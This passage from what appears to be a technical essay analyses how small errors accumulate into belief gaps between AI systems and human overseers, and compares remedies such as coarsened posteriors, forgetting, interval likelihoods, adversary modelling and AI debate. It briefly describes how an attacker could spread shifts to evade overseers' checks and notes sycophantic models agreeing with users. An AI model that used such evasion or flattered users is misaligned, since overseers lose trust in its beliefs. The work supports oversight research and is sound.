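The 55% coin shows how severe this could be. A beta distribution with parameters that add up to eight roughly reproduces the answers that Kahneman and Tversky collected. With that spread, a huge sample with 55% heads gives the doubter only 0.16 nats in favour of 55% over 45%. Someone who began at even odds ends at 54%, and someone who began 90% sure of the wrong hypothesis ends 88% sure of it. (The choice of spread is an illustration, and Benjamin and colleagues know of no data on samples larger than 1,000.)

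The two accounts predict opposite gaps on the same 1,000 tosses. An exact Bayesian typically gains 20 nats. If a person weighs each toss separately, with the errors in the table, their figures add up to about 26 nats, so the system looks too cautious by 6 nats. If a person looks at the whole tally and reasons like the doubter, they gain 0.16 nats, so the system looks overconfident by almost 20 nats.

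The way overseers collect the human's judgements can determine the direction of the gap between system and human. Benjamin and colleagues stress that any model of this error needs a theory of how people group their evidence, and that little research exists to guide one. The card experiments support this concern, because participants reacted less to several cards together than to a single card carrying the same total evidence.

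The wording of the question matters too. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information under-reacted when they inferred a hidden state but over-reacted when they revised forecasts of future outcomes. Overseers should therefore choose the form of the question before they measure a gap and keep it fixed afterwards. The complexity of the material may also matter. The model in Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predicts over-reaction in complex environments, and most real records are more complex than a deck of cards.

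### When two honest Bayesians agree

Even perfect reasoners don't always converge, but David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesians who watch the same observations will eventually make nearly identical forecasts of everything still to come if neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. These forecasts include events that depend on the whole infinite sequence, such as the long-run share of heads in repeated coin tosses.

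A constant difference in likelihoods can violate that condition. Someone certain that a coin is fair gives probability one to a long-run share of exactly 50% heads, while someone certain that the rate of heads is 51% gives that probability zero. So the theorem is reassuring about different priors over a shared list of hypotheses, but not about a steady shift in likelihood. It also guarantees agreement only about future observations, so two people can predict the same observations and still disagree about which hypothesis explains them.

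Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed how easily this happens in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016). In their simplest setting, one of two hypotheses, A or B, is true, and each signal is either "a" or "b". A signal matches the true hypothesis with probability p. If both reasoners know p and it is above 50%, they both learn the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues instead assume that the reasoners are slightly unsure of p.

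The following numbers are illustrative. The human is 99% sure that p lies between 59% and 61%, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over every value from 0 to 100%. The system does the same, except that its favoured range is 69% to 71%. Both start at even odds, and a very long record turns out to contain 60% "a" signals. If A is true, p must be 60%. If B is true, p must be 40%, because only the "b" signals match. Each reasoner's log-odds therefore settle at:

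ln[f(0.60)/f(0.40)]

where f is the density that the reasoner gave to each value of p beforehand. The human's density is 49.51 at 60% and 0.01 at 40%, which gives 8.5 nats and a belief in A of 99.98%. For the system, both values fall outside the favoured range and have the same density of 0.01. Its log-odds stay at zero and its belief stays at 50%.

More signals will never close this gap, because they only make the estimated share of "a" more precise. The two already agree about that share and will make the same forecast of the next signal, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies. Reducing the doubt widens the gap. If each assigns only 0.01% probability to unexpected values of p, the human's log-odds rise to 13.1 nats while the system's stay at zero. But with no doubt at all, both would take a majority of "a" signals as evidence for A and would agree.

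The result depends on how the system's uncertainty about p is distributed. If it followed a normal distribution with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, 60% would be five standard deviations from the mean and 40% would be fifteen, so the system would favour A by 100 nats. The disagreement is permanent here because each reasoner instead treats all surprising values of p as equally plausible. Overseers who suspect this cause should look for evidence about p itself, such as past cases where the source's signals can be compared with a known answer.

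### Messages that change along the way

Acemoglu and colleagues' reasoners start with different ideas about the signals. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, derive lasting disagreement among people with the same prior. In their model, independent sources each observe a fact, and their messages pass through a chain of people before reaching a learner. At each step a message may flip from "true" to "false" or the reverse.

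If M is one minus the sum of the two flip rates, the share of "true" messages after T steps is only M^T higher for a true claim than for a false one. With a 10% flip rate in each direction and 20 steps, the learner receives "true" in 50.6% of messages if the claim is true and in 49.4% if it is false. A learner who knows the flip rates exactly can still detect this difference, but it takes about 7,500 chains for the difference to reach two standard errors.

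Slight uncertainty about the flip rates removes even that possibility. If "false" turns into "true" 10.23% of the time and "true" into "false" 9.77% of the time, a false claim also produces 50.6% "true" messages. A learner who can't rule out those rates can't tell which explanation is right, however many chains there are. Jackson and colleagues prove that, as the chains get longer, a learner with any such uncertainty eventually learns nothing, even from an unlimited number of sources.

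People close to the sources can still learn, so two Bayesians with the same prior may disagree simply because one heard the news at second hand and the other at twentieth hand. A system and a human can disagree for this reason if the system reads original documents and the human reads summaries of summaries. It helps to record how many times each report has been passed on, because comparing reports with different counts gives the learner information about how often a report flips when someone passes it on.

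### Dividing a gap into parts

The possible causes call for different remedies, so overseers need to know how much of a gap each one explains. They can find out by replaying the record while replacing the system's inputs one at a time:

1. Replay it with the human's prior.
2. Replay it with the human's likelihoods as well, judged one report at a time.
3. Leave out each source in turn and see how much of the difference found in step 2 disappears.
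4. Merge reports that depend on one another, so that each original account counts once.

In an invented example, a system and a panel of people study 40 reports on whether a chemical plant is leaking. The system ends with log-odds of 7.0 nats in favour of a leak, a probability of about 99.9%. The panel reads the whole record and ends at 1.0 nat, or 73%, so the gap is 6.0 nats.

| Replay of the invented record | Log-odds for a leak (nats) | Gap removed (nats) |
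|---|---|---|
| Original run | 7.0 | |
| With the panel's prior | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| With the panel's likelihoods too | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| With dependent reports merged too | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Panel's own belief | 1.0 | 0.5 left over |

The system began at even odds and the panel at 27%, which accounts for one nat of the gap. For the next step, 25 people judged each report. With a scatter of 0.3 nats per judgement, the total for 40 reports has a standard error of about 0.4 nats. With only one judgement per report, the standard error would have been 1.9 nats, too large to be much use.

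Leaving out one source at a time shows where the 2.4 nats came from. Without the ten reports from one local website, the difference in likelihoods falls to 0.5 nats. Those ten reports therefore contributed 1.9 nats, or 0.19 each, while the other 30 contributed about 0.02 each, which could easily be chance. This step locates a difference the table already counts, so it has no separate row.

Twelve of the 40 reports retell three accounts, so nine are repeats. Each repeat is worth 0.23 nats by the panel's figures, and merging them removes 2.1 nats of the gap. The remaining 0.5 nats may be error in the panel's judgements, or the panel may have given the record as a whole less weight than its parts justified.

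With two hypotheses, the overseers can replace the prior and the likelihoods in either order and get the same part of the gap for each, because log-odds add. But if they had merged the repeated reports before replacing the likelihoods, they would have removed nine reports at the system's likelihoods instead of the panel's, which would have changed the parts due to the likelihoods and the merging.

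When there are more than two hypotheses, even the prior and the likelihoods can interact. Suppose a system gives A, B and C equal priors and counts 3 nats of evidence against C relative to the other two. The human gives C ten times the prior of A or B and considers the evidence neutral. The gap in the log-odds of A against all its rivals is 2.35 nats. The prior accounts for 0.36 nats of this gap if overseers replace the system's prior with the human's before replacing the likelihoods, but 1.70 if they replace it afterwards, because a higher prior for C matters much more once the evidence no longer counts against C. Overseers can average the two orders, which gives the prior 1.03 nats and the likelihoods 1.32. They can also compare the hypotheses in pairs, where the contributions of the prior and the likelihoods are the same in either order.

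Overseers with many gaps to explain can estimate the parts by regression. Augenblick and colleagues did this in a follow-up with another 500 people, whose priors for one deck were a half, a third or a quarter. They fitted the equation:

stated log-odds = α × prior log-odds + γ × evidence

A correct Bayesian has α, the weight on the prior, and γ, the weight on the evidence, both equal to one. When the equation was fitted separately for each strength of evidence, γ was above one for weak cards and below one for strong ones. People also gave too little weight to the prior when the card was strong, but not when it was weak. The same regression on a system's log-odds would show whether it underweights the prior or misweighs the evidence.

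### Which side is wrong

Dividing a gap into parts doesn't show whether the system or the human made the error. In the invented case, the system was clearly wrong to count repeats as fresh evidence, but either side could have been right about how much weight the website's reports deserved. Items with known answers can settle such questions. If they show that the human is wrong, the overseers still have to choose whether the system should match the human's actual belief or the belief the human would hold without the error.

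Another check doesn't need a human reference at all. Augenblick and colleagues used it on market prices, where nobody knows the correct belief. It compares two quantities:

movement = sum of the squared changes in the belief

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end

If a Bayesian has a correct prior and correct likelihoods, the average movement in its beliefs equals the average reduction in its uncertainty, whatever process produces the evidence. Over-reacting to evidence tends to make the movement too large, and under-reacting tends to make it too small.

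The system that reads 0.50 as 0.51 fails this check badly. As its belief climbs from 50% to 99%, its uncertainty falls by 0.24, but its movement is only about 0.002 because every step is tiny and in the same direction. A belief updated correctly on tosses of the 60% coin would rise about as fast on average but would reverse many times, so the smoothness of the climb reveals the error.

The contrast is weaker when there is real evidence in both directions. If a system watching the 55% coin overcounts the evidence for the truth by 0.02 nats per toss, its average movement falls from about 0.25 to 0.11, using a continuous approximation. Movement also varies a lot between belief histories, so overseers need many of them to detect a difference of that size. The check can show that a system's beliefs are not those of a well-calibrated Bayesian, but it can't identify the cause.

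### Signs of an adversary

An adversary usually wants a particular conclusion, so shifts that nearly all favour one hypothesis are suspicious. So are shifts that come mostly from one source, like the website in the invented case, or that begin when a new source joins the record. But accidental faults, such as a misspecified model or a badly calibrated instrument, can produce the same patterns. Jackson and colleagues' results depend only on how often messages flip, so they are the same whether people misheard the messages or changed them on purpose.

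An error is more telling if its direction changes to suit the conclusion. A faulty thermometer that reads 2 degrees high does so whether a high reading supports A or B. If it reads too high when a high reading supports A and too low when a low reading supports A, calibration can't explain the errors. Overseers can look for this pattern by using the same source on several questions, including some where nobody gains from the answer. Even then, a sincere partisan may make the same errors, and so may a language model that tends to agree with its user. The human's own preferences can also bias the reference in this way.

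How much a suspicious pattern should count depends on how common adversaries are. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of gaps involve an adversary, and that adversaries produce the pattern 90% of the time and honest faults produce it 30% of the time. Seeing the pattern then raises the probability of an adversary to only about 14%. Of these figures, overseers are most likely to forget how often honest faults produce the pattern, which they can estimate from past gaps whose causes they know.

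The absence of a pattern in the shifts doesn't rule out tampering. An attacker who knows what overseers look for can spread the shifts over many sources and add some in the opposite direction, though this slows the drift. Firmer evidence has to come from outside the system's beliefs, such as an original document that differs from the copy in the record, or a log that shows who changed an entry and when.

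## Limiting what many small shifts can add up to

The belief gap keeps growing while overseers look for its cause, and they can't remove every cause they find. Some methods cap the gap. Others let it grow but stop the system from acting on a conclusion that small errors could have produced. Most of these methods also limit the effect of valid evidence, because a running sum doesn't distinguish a nat of valid evidence from a nat of error.

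### Coarsened posteriors

Ordinary Bayesian updating assumes that the observed data follow the model exactly. In *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) instead assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that do follow the model. They condition on the ideal data being close to the observed data, rather than identical to them, which gives a coarsened posterior.

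They measure closeness by the KL divergence between the frequencies in the record and those in the ideal data. Since they don't know how much corruption to allow, they give the permitted divergence an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. Ideal data at a divergence of D from the record then count as close with probability e^(−αD), and each hypothesis gets the weight:

prior × average of e^(−αD) over the ideal data that the hypothesis could produce

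An approximation simplifies the average. With n observations, the frequencies in the ideal data scatter around the hypothesis's predictions in a roughly normal curve, with a variance proportional to 1/n. The factor e^(−αD) is also roughly a normal curve, with a variance proportional to 1/α. Averaging one over the other adds the variances, giving 1/n + 1/α where exact conditioning would give 1/n. The record therefore counts as 1/(1/n + 1/α) observations instead of n, which is the same as raising the likelihood to the power α/(α + n). For two hypotheses:

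log-odds = prior log-odds + [α/(α + n)] × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ)

Miller and Dunson regard this derivation as well founded when an observation can take only finitely many values, and as a heuristic otherwise.

When n is much smaller than α, the power is close to one and tempering has little effect. When n is much larger than α, the whole record counts for about as much as α observations. Tempering with a fixed power does not limit the record's total weight in this way. With a power of one half, a shift of 0.02 nats per observation still adds up to a gap of 100 nats over 10,000 observations, instead of 200.

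Under coarsening, a steady shift of 0.02 nats can never add up to more than 0.02 × α nats, which is 2 nats when α = 100. In the running example, the belief in A levels off at 88% instead of approaching certainty.

Undistorted evidence that arrives at 0.020 nats per observation can't add more than 2 nats either, so the system never becomes more than 88% sure of the truth. Like any tempering, coarsening weakens a reversed conclusion but doesn't correct it. In the earlier case of the 55% coin and a shift of 0.03 nats, coarsening changes the total after 1,000 tosses from about −10 nats to about −0.9, which raises the belief in the truth from 0.005% to 29%. Overseers are less likely to act on such a weak conclusion.

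Miller and Dunson's simplest experiment uses almost the same numbers as the running example. It tests whether a coin is fair or has some other rate of heads, with all other rates equally likely. The coin is fair, but corrupted records make it appear to land heads 51% of the time. By their formula, an ordinary Bayesian gives the fair coin a probability of less than one in a million after 100,000 tosses. To tolerate errors of about two percentage points, they set α to 1/(2 × 0.02²), or 1,250. The belief that the coin is fair then levels off at about 96%. If the record shows 56% heads, well outside the tolerance, that belief falls to about 0.3%.

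They also tried the method on more complicated models.

| Data | Question | Ordinary posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated time series, 10,000 points | How many past values affect the next one? (Truth: 4) | Far more than 4 | Mostly 4, for α from 100 to 1,200 |
| Simulated regression, up to 50,000 points | How many coefficients are not zero? (Truth: 2) | More as the data grow | 2, with α = 50 |
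| Simulated measurements from two skewed groups | How many groups are there? | More as the data grow | 2, with α = 100 |
| Birth weights of 2,379 infants | Which of 71 variables predict weight? | About 10 | Usually only body length, with α = 100 |
| Velocities of 4,215 galaxies | How do they cluster? | Many small clusters | Three or four large ones, for α of about 100 to 500 |

In the regression with 10,000 points, the ordinary 95% intervals for three of the six coefficients were far from the true values. All six coarsened intervals contained the true values, although some were much wider than necessary.

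These experiments all compare a simple explanation with more flexible ones. Bayesian updating penalises a flexible model, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations, while the advantage from fitting small errors in the data grows in proportion to that number. Coarsening caps the evidence, which keeps the penalty large enough to matter. When two hypotheses are equally simple, such as a 55% coin and a 45% coin, neither is penalised relative to the other, so coarsening lowers the system's confidence without improving its choice.

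The method also needs a value for α, and Miller and Dunson have no way to learn one from the data. In the regression, they chose it using their knowledge of the true answer. *The evolution of genetic drift over 50,000 generations* (2026), a study of laboratory cultures, set α to 500 because simulations suggested this was the largest value that still had a modest effect. Tempering in general has some theoretical support. *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors* (2026) cites a proof by Medina and colleagues that tempering a misspecified model brings its posterior closer, in KL divergence, to the posterior of a correct, more flexible model.

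Coarsening works badly when a few strong observations are mixed with many weak ones, because the power depends only on the number of observations. The earlier record of 10,000 documents, of which 100 carry 0.5 nats each, contains about 60 nats of honest evidence. With α = 100, only 0.6 nats remain, giving a belief of 64%. Anyone who can pad the record with irrelevant documents can therefore keep the system undecided. Overseers can give each source its own α so that padding one doesn't dilute the others, but each source can then add its own 2 nats of error.

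### Forgetting old evidence

A system with exponential forgetting shrinks its log-odds slightly before adding each new term:

new log-odds = λ × old log-odds + ℓ

Each step multiplies the belief gap by λ, a number just below one, and adds the shift, so the gap levels off at the shift divided by (1 − λ). With λ = 0.99 and a shift of 0.02 nats, the limit is 2 nats, the same as for coarsening with α = 100. The total from honest evidence of 0.020 nats per observation again levels off at 2 nats on average.

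Coarsening gives every observation the same weight, while forgetting halves an observation's weight after another 69 have arrived. If someone tampers with 1,000 observations and then stops, forgetting halves the resulting gap within 69 more observations, but coarsening takes another 1,100. Forgetting is therefore a good choice for faults that come and go, and for questions whose answers change, where old evidence would mislead the system anyway.

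Forgetting is a poor choice for a question with a fixed answer, because the belief never settles. On an endless run of tosses of the 55% coin, the log-odds vary by about 1.4 nats either side of their average of 2, and the system leans towards the wrong hypothesis about 8% of the time. Under coarsening, the variation is about 0.2 nats after 10,000 tosses and keeps shrinking. Forgetting also makes a late attack easier, since the latest 300 observations carry 95% of the weight.

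### Returning to a belief that a human has checked

Overseers can also stop the system at regular intervals and replace its log-odds with a belief a human has formed from the same record. The gap then never exceeds the shift per observation times the number of observations in an interval, plus any error in the human's belief. With a shift of 0.02 nats, doing this every 100 observations keeps the system's part of the gap to at most 2 nats. Genuine evidence can still accumulate without limit, because the human's belief carries it from one interval to the next.

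This approach takes more human work than testing for drift, because a person has to weigh all the new evidence instead of a sample. If that person weighs each of the 100 new observations with a scatter of 0.3 nats, each check introduces a random error of about 3 nats, which is more than the drift it removes. The benefit appears only over a long record. After 100 checks, the random errors typically add up to about 30 nats, while the steady shift would have added up to 200.

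The human also has to reach the new belief independently. Suppose reviewers look at the system's figure, approve it if it seems within 2 nats of reasonable, and use it as the baseline for the next check. A drift of 2 nats between checks passes every time, so after 100 checks the gap is 200 nats, the same as it would be without any checks. Reviewers who rely on summaries written by the system face a similar problem, because the summaries may be biased in the same direction as its likelihoods.

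An easier kind of reset returns the system to its starting state. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI research agent that works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre, which limits how many coordinated actions the agent can take. This would also erase any drift in the agent's beliefs, except for what it had written down. If the agent treats the earlier paper as evidence in its next run, the drift can continue from there.

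### Interval likelihoods

Overseers can leave the running sum alone and change the rule for acting on it. They allow each log-likelihood ratio an error of up to ε nats, and calculate what the total would be if every error had favoured the conclusion:

worst-case log-odds = prior log-odds + ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ − nε

The system acts only if the worst case still passes the threshold for action. If its average error is at most ε and it shares the human's prior, the human's own figures would also pass.

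With this method, the system needs more observations to reach a conclusion. If honest evidence provides 0.020 nats per observation and ε is 0.015, the worst-case log odds grow by only 0.005 nats per observation, so reaching 99% takes about 920 observations instead of 230. If ε is 0.020 or more, the system never reaches 99%. The delay is much shorter when the evidence is stronger. For example, when the system is deciding between a 60% coin and a 40% coin, each toss provides 0.081 nats, and an ε of 0.020 raises the number of tosses needed only from 57 to 75.

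If ε is too small, the method only delays the mistake. In the running example, with an ε of 0.015, the system reaches 99% confidence in the false belief after about 960 observations instead of about 230. Overseers can estimate a suitable ε from a random sample of human judgements, but if the scatter is 0.3 nats, they need about 14,000 judgements to measure the average error to within 0.005 nats.

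Leaving out weak evidence can help. In the mixed record of 10,000 documents, an ε of 0.01 can take as much as 100 nats off a total of 60, so the system can't conclude anything. If the overseers exclude the 9,900 weak documents, the remaining 100 still provide 49 nats in the worst case. Overseers should choose what to exclude by source or type before anyone weighs the documents, since excluding them for their content would introduce a new bias.

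Interval likelihoods and coarsening lead to the same decisions in one common case. If a system starts at even odds and acts when its log-odds pass T nats, the coarsened log-odds pass T exactly when:

ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ > T + n × T/α

This is the interval rule with ε equal to T/α. Acting at 99% on a coarsened posterior with α = 100 therefore allows for an error of 0.046 nats per observation. Overseers can use this to choose α, by dividing the threshold for action by the largest average shift they consider plausible. For a threshold of 4.6 nats and a shift of 0.02, α should be no more than 230. (Like the figures for forgetting and checked beliefs, this is arithmetic and not an experimental result.)

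### Why methods for outliers are not enough

Robust statistics mostly deals with outliers, observations that are badly wrong. A common protection, in the style of Peter Huber, limits what any one observation can contribute. A system that keeps a running sum of log-likelihood ratios would reduce any ratio above a limit c to c, and raise any ratio below −c to −c. With a limit of 1 nat, a forged document that would have added 5 nats adds only 1. But the limit doesn't affect a document that the system counts as 0.22 nats when it should count as 0.20, and 10,000 such documents still produce a gap of 200 nats.

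Other outlier-resistant methods have the same weakness. The median is one of the most resistant estimates, but if a faulty instrument adds 0.02 to every measurement, the median also rises by 0.02.

A very low limit on how much each toss can count sometimes works. If the system undercounts the evidence for the 55% coin by 0.03 nats on every toss, heads count for +0.17 nats and tails for −0.23. With a limit of 0.1 nats, they count for +0.1 and −0.1, and the system again favours the truth.

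However, a low limit can also reverse a correct conclusion. Suppose a warning light comes on 1% of days if a machine is sound and 10% of days if it is faulty. A quiet day adds 0.095 nats in favour of "sound", and a warning adds 2.3 nats in favour of "faulty". If the machine is faulty, the evidence favours "faulty" by an average of 0.14 nats per day. If each day's evidence is limited to 0.1 nats, the evidence instead favours "sound" by an average of 0.076 nats per day, because the rare warnings no longer outweigh the many quiet days.

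Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, prove much stronger guarantees against outliers for systems that track a changing quantity. In their model, each reading has a fixed probability, below one half, of falling under an adversary's control. The adversary can change those readings to any values and coordinate the changes, and the filter has no information about which readings are false. A single false reading can cause an arbitrarily large error in an ordinary Kalman filter. Their algorithm does nearly as well as a filter given the locations of the clean readings, and the gap shrinks as the corrupted fraction falls.

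This model doesn't cover a steady small shift, because such a shift affects every reading and leaves no clean ones for the algorithm to recover. The model also assumes that the adversary can't choose which readings to corrupt. Chen and colleagues show that strong guarantees are impossible if it can, and someone who edits documents usually can.

The H-infinity filter, an older method that Chen and colleagues also discuss, is better suited to small shifts. It minimises the worst-case error, assuming that every disturbance could be hostile but that all of them are limited in size. Chen and colleagues consider that limit unreasonable in many settings, because large outliers occur. Overseers who expect occasional gross errors as well as a steady small shift need protection against both.

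### Modelling the adversary

A system can include possible tampering in its likelihoods by calculating how probable the recorded observation would be if a hypothesis were true and someone might have altered the record. Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time under hypothesis A and 45% under hypothesis B, and someone may have changed up to 20% of the heads to tails. The system treats all rates of tampering in that range as equally likely. The record could then show anywhere from 44% to 55% heads under A, and from 36% to 45% under B.

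If a long record shows 50% heads, an ordinary Bayesian finds no evidence either way. The system that allows for tampering becomes almost certain of A, because this kind of tampering can't turn a 45% coin into a 50% one. If the record shows 44.5% heads, either hypothesis could explain it once tampering is allowed for. Over 10,000 tosses, the ordinary Bayesian gains about 220 nats of evidence for B, while the other system stays close to even odds.

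*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops this approach for predictive models. It represents the adversary as a channel, a probability distribution over the altered versions of a clean input. A reactive defence infers which clean inputs might have produced the one it receives and averages the predictions for them. A proactive defence trains the model on simulated attacks. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) had already modelled uncertainty about the attacker, but only for classifiers.

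The table shows how often several versions of a Bayesian neural network correctly identified handwritten digits, before and after a strong attack that adjusted each image in 50 steps.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87% | 14% |
| Proactive, against a learned adversary | 96% | 60% |
| Proactive, against a mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% |
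| Reactive, with the model updated on each input | 89% | 81% |

The defence against a learned adversary also did well at predicting wine quality. Its typical error rose from 0.79 to 0.96 under the worst attack, while the undefended model's rose from 0.75 to 22.

These results don't yet extend to gradual drift. The attacks alter single inputs after training, and the framework assumes the training data are clean. Most of the defences also assume new inputs reveal almost nothing about the model's parameters, whereas in a running sum every new observation is supposed to change the belief. The reactive defence in the table drops that assumption, but it needs the whole training set for every prediction. Arce and colleagues leave extending the work from robust predictions to robust decisions for future research.

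A model of the adversary can also be wrong. In the coin example, the system expects an adversary to change heads to tails. If B is true and the adversary instead changes a tenth of the tails to heads, the record shows 50.5% heads and the system becomes almost certain of A. Modelling tampering also doesn't help if the record is intact but the system's likelihoods are wrong.

### Stable arguments in AI debate

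AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too complex for people to check. Two systems argue about a claim, and a human judges only the small point on which the argument ends. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one system, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. This method is meant to defeat arguments whose flaw neither system can find.

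The prover's argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not greatly affect the truth of the main claim. If the prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Instability therefore limits which questions a debate can answer, but doesn't help a false claim win. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability.

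*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) expresses the sensitivity of an argument as a number, ρ. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it, and the prover says that two thirds of them meet both conditions. If the claim is false, the prover must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it counted in favour. An opponent who checks one of the papers counted in favour at random then has at least a one in four chance of finding an error, and ρ is 4. By the same calculation, ρ is 11 for a majority of 55% and 51 for a majority of 51%. If the prover counts 50 papers out of 99, a single error would change the answer, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Under the new protocol, the prover loses if the opponent shows that its argument is too sensitive.

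The subclaims can have subclaims of their own. The opponent finds an error through d levels with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would find an error 99% of the time. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking every branch would take nearly a million checks. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better unless it uses some knowledge of how human judgements work.

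Neither paper applies its condition to a running sum of likelihoods, and the subclaims in both have yes-or-no answers. But a conclusion that rests on 230 observations that each contribute 0.02 nats is fragile in a similar way, because changing every likelihood by 2% would cancel it. Debate and interval likelihoods deal with this fragility by withholding any answer that small errors could change.

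A debate can still go wrong if the human judgements at the end are wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that humans are wrong on at most some small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. It lets the system arguing against a claim overrule the human on questions of that system's choice, up to that fraction. When both systems have unlimited computing power, the claim then wins only if some argument for it survives errors on any set of questions within that limit.

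Whether the assumption holds depends on where the questions come from. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but the debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions that mostly fall within that 1%.

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai objected that no experiment can establish the error rate, because many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the human ones. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply more accurate answers. Failing that, he said, developers could raise the assumed error rate until the system stopped making progress, and then lower it a little. He admitted that this wasn't a great option, because it bases the rate on competitiveness instead of safety.

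The same objection applies to choosing α, λ or ε. It is less serious for belief drift, because the reference is a human's belief, which overseers can sample directly. A more basic problem is that Irving's assumption, like that of the robust Kalman filter, is about large errors in a small fraction of cases. A person who weighs every piece of evidence slightly wrongly might answer nearly every yes-or-no question correctly and still make a running sum inaccurate. Errors accumulate when they are in the same direction. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that tired or rushed people make mostly random errors, while manipulation can push their errors in one direction.

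### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how the honest evidence rate compares with the largest plausible shift. When the evidence is much stronger than the shift, interval likelihoods add little delay and are probably the best default for decisions that are hard to reverse. When it is weaker, ceilings and intervals can at best keep the system undecided. Overseers then have to reduce the shift, for example by making the likelihoods add up to one or by subtracting a bias they have measured.

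| Method | Effect on a shift of 0.02 nats | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsened posterior, α = 100 | Gap stays below 2 nats | Caps honest evidence in the same proportion | Choosing between simple and flexible models that are slightly wrong |
| Forgetting, λ = 0.99 | Gap stays below 2 nats | Caps honest evidence, and the belief never settles | Changing facts and temporary faults |
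| Human-checked belief every 100 observations | Gap stays below 2 nats plus the human's error | A person must weigh all the new evidence | Slow, important questions |
| Interval likelihoods, ε = 0.02 | Gap grows, but the shift alone can't trigger action | Delay, or no answer if the evidence is weak | Decisions that are hard to reverse |
| Clipping at 1 nat | Usually none | Weakens rare, strong evidence | A few gross errors |
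| Model of the adversary | Can remove the shift if the model includes its cause | Misleads if the model is wrong | Known kinds of tampering |
| Stability condition in debate | No direct limit, but rejects fragile arguments | Leaves some true claims unproved | Claims that break down into yes-or-no subclaims |

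## Measuring gradual belief drift in language models

The calculations so far assume a system that keeps a running sum of log-likelihood ratios. A language model keeps no such sum. It computes each answer anew from its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, so overseers can't look up its belief in a log or check that the terms add up. Experiments are needed to find out whether small errors accumulate in such a system.

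Language models are only loosely Bayesian, even with a single piece of evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the prior probability of an outcome, the likelihood of some evidence with and without that outcome, and the posterior. It then compared each model's stated posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from the other three figures. The questions were about how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would find it acceptable. The typical (root mean square) difference was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral 7B. Going from 50% to 77%, a 27-point change, takes 1.2 nats, sixty times the shift in the running example.

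Even errors this large cause drift only if they lean the same way and add up.

### Eliciting a belief

Overseers can measure how far a context has moved a model's belief in four steps:

1. Put a question to fresh copies of the model, without the context.
2. Put the same question, in the same words, to copies that have the context.
3. Convert both sets of answers to log-odds and subtract the first from the second.
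4. Subtract the movement that the context justifies.

For example, if the fresh copies give hypothesis A a probability of 60% and the copies that read the material give it 80%, the log-odds have moved by 0.98 nats. If a person who read the same material would move by 0.5 nats, the model has moved 0.48 nats too far. Separate copies are better than one long session because a model that has already answered the question may repeat its earlier answer.

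The last step is the hardest. People can weigh the material, but their judgments are noisy and expensive, as described earlier. Overseers can also use irrelevant material, which should not move the belief at all. Atwell and colleagues use the model's own likelihoods as the standard, which needs no human judges and works on questions without a known answer. However, this only tests whether the model is self-consistent. A model that assigns a likelihood of 0.51 when the correct value is 0.50, and then applies Bayes' rule perfectly, has no error by this standard, however far its belief drifts.

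Overseers can miss large changes in a model's belief if they collect only yes-or-no answers. If a model answers "no" to the same question ten times, its chance of answering "yes" could still be as high as 26%. A belief that rose from 0.1% to 5%, a movement of almost 4 nats, would usually still produce ten "no" answers. Counting changed answers is even cruder, because it misses a fall from 99% to 60% (4.2 nats) but records a fall from 51% to 49% (0.08 nats) as a reversal.

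The wording of the question also affects the measurement. When Atwell and colleagues asked models how many times out of ten they would call a statement true, instead of asking for its probability, the typical error rose from 27 to 50 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 20 to 42 for GPT-4o-mini. Using the same wording with and without the context removes any effect that is equal in both, but the context may also change how the model responds to the wording. Overseers can check for this by also asking about the opposite claim, since the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

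### Debate, persuasion and reading

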